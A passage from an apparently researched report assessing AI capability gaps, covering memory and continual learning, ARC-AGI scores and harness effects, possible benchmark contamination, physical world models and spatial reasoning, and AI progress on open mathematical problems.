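Hendrycks and colleagues define long-term memory storage as the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". Their tests include following a user's past corrections without a reminder, carrying out a procedure when given its name, retelling a film and repeating a text exactly after a delay. A model that does these while the material is still in its context window is using working memory, which they score separately.

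The blog post *Continual Learning* says GPT-5 scored zero because models cannot update their weights after deployment and lack structured control over an external memory. It gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

A notes file could solve the robot's problem. It could also store a user's corrections or the steps of a procedure, so an agent with good notes should pass some of the memory tests. Remembering a film would be harder, because written notes leave out most of what was on the screen. Hendrycks and colleagues would still treat the notes as a workaround, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, which is what matters to an employer. A score of zero fairly describes what GPT-5's weights retain from use, but it is a poor guide to what an agent built on such a model can remember.

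*Continual Learning* also distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. An agent that notes that a client disliked a long introduction has stored the experience, but it has learned from it only if it writes a better introduction for a different client. Tests of repeated work can detect that improvement, unlike recall tests.

### A new method or better notes

People who think lasting learning needs a new method can cite an Epoch AI experiment from July, in which an experienced player's advice raised models' scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. The models could not turn good advice into good play, so bad notes were not their only problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, but following instructions like these is closer to copying an answer than to having a skill.

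The models' own notes were poor too. Generality Labs, which audits AI tests, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It also thought the test's set-up held the agents back, and suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this unprompted. An agent with a better scaffold might learn more than these results suggest.

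The results since July favour the other view, that better use of notes and context may be enough. Epoch AI reports that more capable models take better notes and gain more from practice, so models' difficulty with learning on the job looks like a shortfall that shrinks as they improve. *Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast continual learning because it has no measurable progress to extrapolate. Epoch AI's finding weakens that argument, because there is now some progress to measure, at least for learning through notes.

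Larger context windows have had mixed effects. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one. On Earthborne Rangers, the same model did 3.4 percentage points worse with the larger window, and GPT-5.5 did 13.3 points worse. A larger window helps only if the model can find and use what is in it. Software can also preserve more than text. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with an OpenAI adapter that kept its hidden reasoning between calls, R&D World reported.

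Patel expected a first version of continual learning in 2026. If using notes counts as continual learning, the gains on Earthborne Rangers are a plausible early version. But they cover ten playthroughs of one game, and Epoch AI stopped testing 18 playthroughs because the extra practice had little effect. People can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game, so the important difference between people and models may appear only in longer tests.

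### A test over weeks of work

A decisive test would put an agent in a real job for about eight weeks. Suitable work would depend on private knowledge that no model could have seen in training, such as maintaining a company's internal software. Researchers would prepare a large set of tasks and assign them in random order, so that later weeks were no easier than earlier ones. Four kinds of worker would do comparable tasks and get the same feedback:

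- an agent that keeps its notes, files and any changes to its weights throughout;
- a fresh copy of the same agent, which starts each task with only the original instructions;
- a fresh copy that also receives the experienced agent's notes;
- newly hired people with suitable qualifications but no experience of the company.

The gap between the experienced agent and the fresh copy would measure learning, because both have the same prior knowledge. If the fresh copy caught up when it received the notes, the notes would contain everything useful the agent had learned. The researchers should delete finished work from the notes first, or the agent could succeed by reusing old answers. Some tasks in the last week should require familiar skills in a new part of the software, to test whether the learning transfers. If the agent's weights changed, it should also repeat some general tests it took before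 it started, to check for forgetting.

A small sample could easily miss a real difference. If the fresh copy succeeds on 60% of tasks and the experienced agent on 70%, researchers need about 360 tasks for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is about nine tasks per working day over eight weeks, so most would have to be short.

If notes and long contexts are enough to learn on the job, the experienced agent should keep improving for as long as the new employees do. If lasting learning needs a new method, the agent should level off after a few days while the employees keep improving. The case for a barrier would be strongest if successive models levelled off at about the same point, even with better scaffolds and larger context windows.

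## Whether models can solve unfamiliar problems from few examples

People can often work out the rule of a new puzzle from two or three examples. François Chollet's ARC tests measure this ability. Language models scored close to zero on the first version until 2024, but by November 2026 the best ones could win nearly every game in the newest version, usually in fewer moves than people. It is less clear whether they can now handle unfamiliar problems in general or have mainly become good at problems like those in ARC.

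### Chollet's definition of intelligence

A chess match between a person and a program shows which plays better, but not which would learn a different game faster. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like with built-in knowledge or more training data. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without some of its weighting terms, his formula for one task is

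efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is its average over a wide range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is higher when practice reveals less of the solution. If two people reach the same level at a new game, the one who knew less beforehand and played fewer rounds is more intelligent by this measure.

A test based on this definition needs problems that require little prior knowledge and come with few examples. Chollet's first version, ARC-AGI-1, uses grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. In one public puzzle, each example shows green lines on a black grid, then the same grid with some black cells turned yellow. The solver has to notice that yellow fills exactly the areas that green encloses, and that green cells touching only at their corners still form a closed line. It then has to fill in a new grid. Every puzzle has a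 different rule, so memorising this rule would not help with other puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the first version, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by acting. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them with less than half the code of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar.

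### How ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people

The score depends on how many actions an agent takes, because each action gives it more experience of the game. Reasoning and running code do not count as actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, it scores

(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that completes three levels with twice the baseline number of actions and then gets stuck scores

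(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 × 25% = 10%

It would score 40% if it matched the baseline on those three levels, even without solving any more. A large rise in the score can therefore come from wasting fewer moves rather than solving more levels.

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games because its designers kept only those in which at least two of ten members of the public finished every level. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% therefore does much better than the average person on this test.

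### Scores from 2020 to November 2026

Making models larger did little on its own to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC puzzles, but not on the hidden ones in the test.

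ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for these models. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* quotes ARC Prize's finding that the released version of o3 did not surpass 3%. Scores then rose quickly on both newer tests:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
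| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists OpenAI's models by family. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave the November scores on the standard setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize does not name the setup behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the gap between that score and 79% suggests the setup was adapted.

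Chollet's doubts about text prediction have held up better than one would expect from these numbers. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The foundation attributes the progress to reasoning during the test, which lets a model adapt to a rule it has not seen. If there was a barrier, it applied to pure text prediction, and reasoning models got past it.

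### What the gap between setups means

The standard setup gives every model the same plain interface. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The setup also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

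ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes for fair comparisons, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. It has since begun publishing both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the setup mattered at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI adapter |
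|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping the model's earlier work made more difference than any amount of extra reasoning. In the standard setup, the model even did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did its thinking in the visible reply, which this setup preserves.

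The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with human testers, because it contains no hints about the games and people do not forget their reasoning after each move. The standard setup also tests whether a model writes down what it will need later. Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on that setup, although both were close to perfect with more memory. Comparing models across setups is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the setup used for Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

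Other scaffolds include more human help. Researchers at Duke University built one around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the score stayed at 0%. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as evidence that such scaffolds don't generalise, and that models could already read the grids well enough to win. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disputes the second claim, arguing that perception, not planning, determines scores on the test.

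A more general procedure worked on nearly all the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had agents write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% with unchanged weights. The score is somewhat inflated, because Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80 and the better score counted. It still suggests that models from before GPT-6 could discover the rules if people gave them a good method. GPT-6 Astra used a similar method without being given it, and recorded each game's objects and rules in a compact notation of its own.

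### Whether developers trained for the test

A developer could raise a model's ARC scores without improving its wider ability to solve unfamiliar problems from few examples. The model would invent millions of similar puzzles and solve them, a program would check the solutions, and the developer would train the model on the successful reasoning. The hidden test puzzles would then differ only in detail from those the model had trained on.

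The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC uses. This shows that the model was trained on ARC material, but not how much that training contributed to its score.

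For ARC-AGI-3, suspicion centred on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 and roughly tied with Fable 5. Its output described the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

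Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, replied that a worse result on one odd game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later stressed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Both explanations could be partly right, with practice on similar games adding to a smaller general improvement.

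Hidden games help to rule out memorised answers. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. Companies' models access the semi-private games through an outside connection, which creates a small risk of a leak. ARC Prize has an academic panel to audit its testing, but five AI companies sponsor the benchmark.

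The competition closes that loophole by running entries without internet access. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and that the best ARC-AGI-2 entry reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026), one of the entrants, describes using an open-weight model that tested guesses with short runs of actions and saved confirmed rules in files. No weights were trained on the test games. Hidden games prevent copying, but Frieder built the system for ARC, so its success can't show how well it would do on other kinds of problem.

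Cost is less useful for choosing between the explanations. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. A run may be expensive because the model tries and rejects many ideas before each move, which the action count does not show, or cheap because the model reasons efficiently or has simply practiced on similar games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar ARC accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold, so cost is still worth reporting.

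Results on other unfamiliar tasks are more informative, and so far they are mixed. The recent gains from practice at Earthborne Rangers suggest that models' progress was not confined to ARC. But GPT-6 Astra won only half of MindTopo's visual games, perhaps partly because they use pictures, while ARC-AGI-3 presents its grids as text.

GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people even when they won. ARC Prize calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the problems people face. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that tests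 like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

The claim that models' scores must collapse on new problems no longer fits the evidence for small worlds with fixed rules. How far the ability extends is still unknown. Researchers outside the AI companies could design several new kinds of task after a model's release and give them to people and to successive models. If the models improved about as much on these tasks as on ARC-AGI-3, the gain would be general. A developer could test the effect of practice by training two otherwise identical models, one with grid puzzles and similar games and one without.

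### Familiar problems with small changes

Another way to test for memorised methods is to change a problem the model probably knows. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Models generally did worse when the numbers changed, although the reasoning required stayed the same. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%. In a question about how many kiwis someone had picked, some models subtracted five because the question mentioned that five were rather small.

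Huang and colleagues built a harder test, *MATH-Perturb* (2025), by altering 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. One kept the original solution method valid, and the other made a small change that stopped it from working. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the problems that needed a new method. Some models applied the old method without checking whether it still worked.

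A model can score lower on an altered problem even if it hadn't memorised the original. The altered version may be harder, and an irrelevant remark can mislead people too, so these tests need human scores on both versions. Both studies also tested old models. More recently, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only slightly lower when researchers disguised planning problems with random names. This suggests that dependence on familiar wording is a shortfall rather than a barrier, but it doesn't show that models notice when a familiar method no longer applies.

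A related weakness is that a model may produce the right output grid for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle without having a rule it can use for anything else. *PotARCin* (2026) tests for this with closely related tasks that use the same rule. For example, someone who understands the puzzle with green lines should also be able to spot a wrongly filled grid.

### How much data people and models need

Data efficiency can mean how much data it takes to build a system or how many examples the system then needs to learn a new skill. People are far more efficient in the first sense. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or over 100,000 times as many words. This comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, because it leaves out years of sight, sound and touch, and whatever evolution built into the brain. The model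 also learns many languages and subjects that no child knows.

Small models can learn some ARC rules from very little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data consisted of about 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden, and no ordinary text. The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. The training puzzles contained every concept that ARC-AGI-1 required, so the network learned to recombine known ideas rather than find new ones.

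The best language models now compare well with people at learning a new skill, at least in ARC's games. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline. But Chollet's formula also includes what a system knew before it started, while ARC-AGI-3 measures only experience with the game itself. If the formula's denominator includes everything Astra learned in training, Astra could learn each game faster than a person and still be much less intelligent by Chollet's definition. An employer would care more about how quickly Astra learns the next task, since the developer has already paid for the training.

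## Whether models understand the physical world

A model can write down the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, but much of what people know about the physical world is hard to put into words. LeCun doubts that a system trained mainly on text can learn it. By late 2026 the best language models could usually work out the layout of a room from a few photographs. They were much worse at judging how a scene would look from another viewpoint, and many models assumed ordinary physics even when a video contradicted it. Systems built on LeCun's alternative to language models have no clear lead.

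### Predicting well and representing the cause

LeCun wants AI to have a world model, an internal representation that predicts what happens next. But a system can predict well without representing the cause. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

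*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses describe only orbits, but Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples. The difference between the two kinds of knowledge therefore shows up on new problems.

People may not meet the higher standard either. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) notes that psychologists disagree about whether people make physical judgments using something like an internal physics engine or separate rules of thumb.

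### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then looked for the law in three steps:

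1. They trained the network a little further to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. This should be easy for a network that already represents masses and distances.
2. They had it estimate the force at points where they had not supplied the answer.
3. They used a program to search for the formula that best fitted those estimates.

The program found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. The examples therefore contained enough information to recover the law.

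Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn roughly what they need to make their predictions. Networks trained on records of games to predict the next move chose legal moves almost every time. But when researchers trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the orbit failure to the set-up. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and measured how accurately they could read two things from its internal activity (1 is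 perfect):

| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse | Prediction of later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law, but too few to fit an ellipse reliably. When given 100 positions, the network fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler did.

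A transformer can therefore represent the force, which is evidence against a barrier in the architecture. But the researchers had to restrict the network to get this result, and the ellipse-fitting version predicted better. Training that rewards only accurate prediction doesn't favor representing the cause when a shortcut works better. Reading the force from a network's activity also doesn't show that the network would use it on a new task, which Vafa and colleagues tested.

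Both studies used small networks trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller trial with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. In the example prompt, multiplying the force by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212 at both points shown, so one known force would have been enough to calculate the rest. The models' training data certainly included Newton's law of gravitation, but the models did not identify this as a case where it applied. The trial covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

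### Spotting impossible events

Infants tend to look longer at events that seem impossible, such as one solid object passing through another. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test with 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos. In the impossible ones, objects vanish while hidden, change shape, jump from place to place or pass through each other. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, for example, a ball rolls straight on or changes direction, with or without a brick in its path. The same motion is possible in one version and impossible in another, so a model can't succeed by recognising a suspicious movement.

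Researchers ask language models whether a video is plausible. Video-prediction systems can't answer questions, so researchers measure how far each system's prediction differs from what happens next. The error should be larger for a physically impossible video than for a possible one. V-JEPA, a system from Meta, follows LeCun's approach. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that V-JEPA predicts abstract features of the missing part of a video instead of generating the pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details.

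The table compares scores on IntPhys 2 with those on the original IntPhys, which used much simpler scenes. Guessing would score 50%.

| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Abstract features | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Abstract features | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed images | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
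| People | | | 96.4% |

The results on simple scenes support LeCun's preference for features over pixels, but his approach lost nearly all of its advantage on realistic scenes. Even the small leads over chance are doubtful, because Bordes and colleagues reported each system's best result from several runs, often about a dozen. The scores also predate the current generation of language models.

A model may answer correctly without detecting the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked where in the picture V-JEPA's prediction error was larger. They first tested a small version, partway through training on video from cameras worn by young children. It got 66 of 150 pairs right by the usual measure, which averages the error over the whole picture. In 19 of those 66, the error was not larger where the impossible event happened. The usual measure can also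 understate what a system has learned. For one larger model, accuracy on whether objects move continuously rose from about 68% to 73% when they counted only the error in the relevant part of the picture.

### Physics that differs from experience

Language models can answer many questions about the physics in a video from what they have read, without using the video. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) therefore uses simulated worlds with altered gravity, friction, bounciness or air resistance, or with a force that pushes moving objects sideways. It also includes ordinary scenes for comparison. Models were asked the same 15,229 questions with and without frames from the videos.

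OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.7% from the text alone, 43.8% with the frames shuffled and 55.9% with the frames in the correct order. The 12-point gain from the correct order suggests that the model used motion as well as the objects in the frames. The main results include no human scores for comparison.

Other models relied heavily on familiar physics. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B usually gave the answer that would be right on Earth, even when the video showed altered physics. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models relied more on remembered facts than on the video when estimating physical quantities. This habit works in most situations, but it would fail when a floor is unexpectedly slippery or a box is heavier than it looks. It also fits Marcus's worry about problems that differ from the training data.

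### Keeping track of space

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPACE, a set of tests based on research into human and animal navigation. In some tests, a model watches a walk through a building and then has to point towards a landmark, pick the correct map or find a shortcut. GPT-4o picked the correct map 33% of the time, compared with 97% for people and 25% for guessing. Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-5 later narrowed the gap on part of SPACE but did not close it.

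Scores have continued to rise on MindCube, a test with questions about the layout of a scene shown in a few separate views. GPT-5 scored about 60%. *SpatialCLI* (2026) reports 70.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.2% for GPT-6 Astra on a smaller version of the test. The figures come from different teams and may not be strictly comparable, but the rise is large.

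Other tests show wider gaps. On *StateSight* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 59%, 33% and 28% on three tasks where people averaged 81%, 69% and 64%. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 61% and people 88% across a broad set of spatial tasks. On *Spatial-IQ* (2026), scores varied by measure, from 69% to 90% for people and from 8% to 56% for GPT-5.4.

Those tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra, but Astra has weaknesses too. It scored only 57% on ViewSpatial, where many questions require taking another person's viewpoint. On 500 new spatial questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), it scored 71.8%, slightly below the 74.2% of Google's much older Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the difference of 12 questions could be chance. OpenAI's own models improved on the same questions, from 53.6% for GPT-4o to 65.8% for GPT-5 and 71.8% for Astra, as we would expect if the weakness were a shortfall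 rather than a barrier.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has combined the views into one scene. Fu and colleagues tried to read the three-dimensional position of each part of the pictures from the internal activity of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They recovered 61% of the positions in the first picture but only 11% of those in the other pictures, which the model could place only by relating the views to each other. Further training on spatial questions raised the model's MindCube score from 46% to 77%, but the share of positions recovered in the other pictures rose only from 11% to 16%.

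The researchers then added a few special tokens and trained the model to store the whole scene in them. They could now recover 65% of the positions in the other pictures, and the final version scored 88% on MindCube, slightly above GPT-6 Astra. To check whether the model used the stored scene, they replaced it with the same scene from the original viewpoint. This changed 9% of answers, compared with 1.6% for a random change of the same size. As with the orbits, the network could represent what the researchers were looking for, but ordinary training had not produced that representation.

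### Whether either approach leads

Neither language models nor feature predictors clearly lead in understanding the physical world. IntPhys 2 is one of the few tests run on both, and both scored near chance on it in 2025. Language models have since improved on spatial questions, which V-JEPA, a feature predictor, can't answer without a language model attached.

Programs that generate video offer another route to a world model, but realistic video is weak evidence of physical accuracy. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) reports that popular generators scored 4.3 to 5 out of 5 on a check for five kinds of physical violation. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) instead measured motion, light, heat and other physical effects in 1,280 generated videos. The best of the eight generators it tested scored 58 out of 100.

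### What a theorem about robots proves

*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) proves that a common type of robot controller must sometimes produce impossible actions. The controller turns random noise into a movement, and a small change in the noise changes the movement only slightly. If some noise values produce a path to the left of a kitchen island and others produce a path to the right, some values in between must produce a path into the island.

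Their lower bound on the failure rate depends on *W*, half the gap between the two sets of safe movements, and *L*, the fastest rate at which the movement can change with the noise. If the noise is normally distributed and the controller uses both routes equally often, the bound becomes

failure rate ≥ 2Φ(*W*/*L*) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio *W*/*L* of 0.1 implies at least 8% impossible movements, and a ratio of 0.01 at least 0.8%. The theorem therefore guarantees some failures, but they could be rare. A designer can also avoid the problem by having the robot first choose left or right and only then generate the movement.

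The theorem is poor evidence that models lack a world model, because it applies even to a controller with perfect information about its surroundings. Soh and Lim's supporting experiments are also limited, since they used small models trained on artificial data. Failures in these models became more common as the number of separate safe options grew. Soh and Lim also use the theorem to explain failures that other researchers had seen in robots, but those failures could have additional causes.

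### Whether general AI needs physical understanding

Under AISI's definition, which concerns cognitive labour, a system could draft contracts or maintain software without being able to predict how a ball bounces. It would have more trouble with cognitive work that involves physical objects, such as designing a machine or planning a laboratory experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues include physical intuition in their definition, as part of visual processing, so a system without it could not score 100%.

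A model can also be good at predicting the effects of its actions in software but fail to understand video. The agents that expressed the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games as programs built a world model in LeCun's sense, at least for small artificial worlds.

### What would count as a barrier

Researchers could test successive language models on new videos of physically impossible events, made after each model's release, and on written lists of where every object in those videos was at each moment. A model that passed the written version but failed the video version would have a problem with vision. The case for a barrier in principle would be strong if language models stayed near chance on both versions while systems like V-JEPA approached human scores on the videos.

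The strongest evidence against a barrier would come from a test using physics that could not be in any model's training data. The model would get a few clips of a world with an unfamiliar force and have to predict the path of an object thrown in a way the clips never showed, so it could not succeed by copying familiar motion. If language models matched people at this, the claim that they can't form a physical world model would be wrong. If they did so only after training on three-dimensional scenes, as in the work of Fu and colleagues, LeCun would be right that text is not enough but wrong that AI needs a different kind of network.

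## Whether AI can produce original discoveries

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and one of these systems helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the same year, experts rejected the work of agents that had to design their own AI research. The claim that AI can only recycle existing ideas is therefore false, but the evidence is still consistent with the narrower claim that AI can't yet do open-ended research well.

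### The claim and the proposed tests

Patel said in April 2025 that language models had memorised nearly every known fact but "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes the remark as typical of its time. Most experts AISI interviewed agreed that a lack of original scientific insight was a major shortcoming. Agents built to write scientific papers had mostly reworked old ideas or pursued uninteresting side questions. The signs of progress AISI named were a larger share of AI hypotheses holding up and AI-written papers appearing in leading journals.

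Checking for the first sign requires counting failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model propose programs and keeps the best, is one of the few for which both counts are available. When mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

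The second sign has partly appeared, since a system called Zochi had a paper accepted at a leading conference in 2025. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that acceptance is weak evidence. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will get in.

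*InnoGym*, a set of 18 engineering and scientific tasks, measures originality more directly. It gives one score for improving on the best known solution and another for using a method unlike earlier ones. A discovery usually needs both, because a new method that performs badly is of little use. Some agents found new methods, but these were too fragile to improve results much.

Famous mathematical problems make a cleaner test. People stated them long before the models existed, and a proof is either valid or not.

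### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

A grid does better at a different scale. If one unit equals five grid steps, each point has 12 others at the right distance, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². That gives about 6*n* pairs. Some longer distances work in even more directions, and the best choice for each *n* gives about

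*n*^(1 + *C* / log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. As OpenAI (2026) explains, the model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least

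*n*^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. This exponent does not shrink, so the new arrangements eventually beat the grid, though only for enormous numbers of points.

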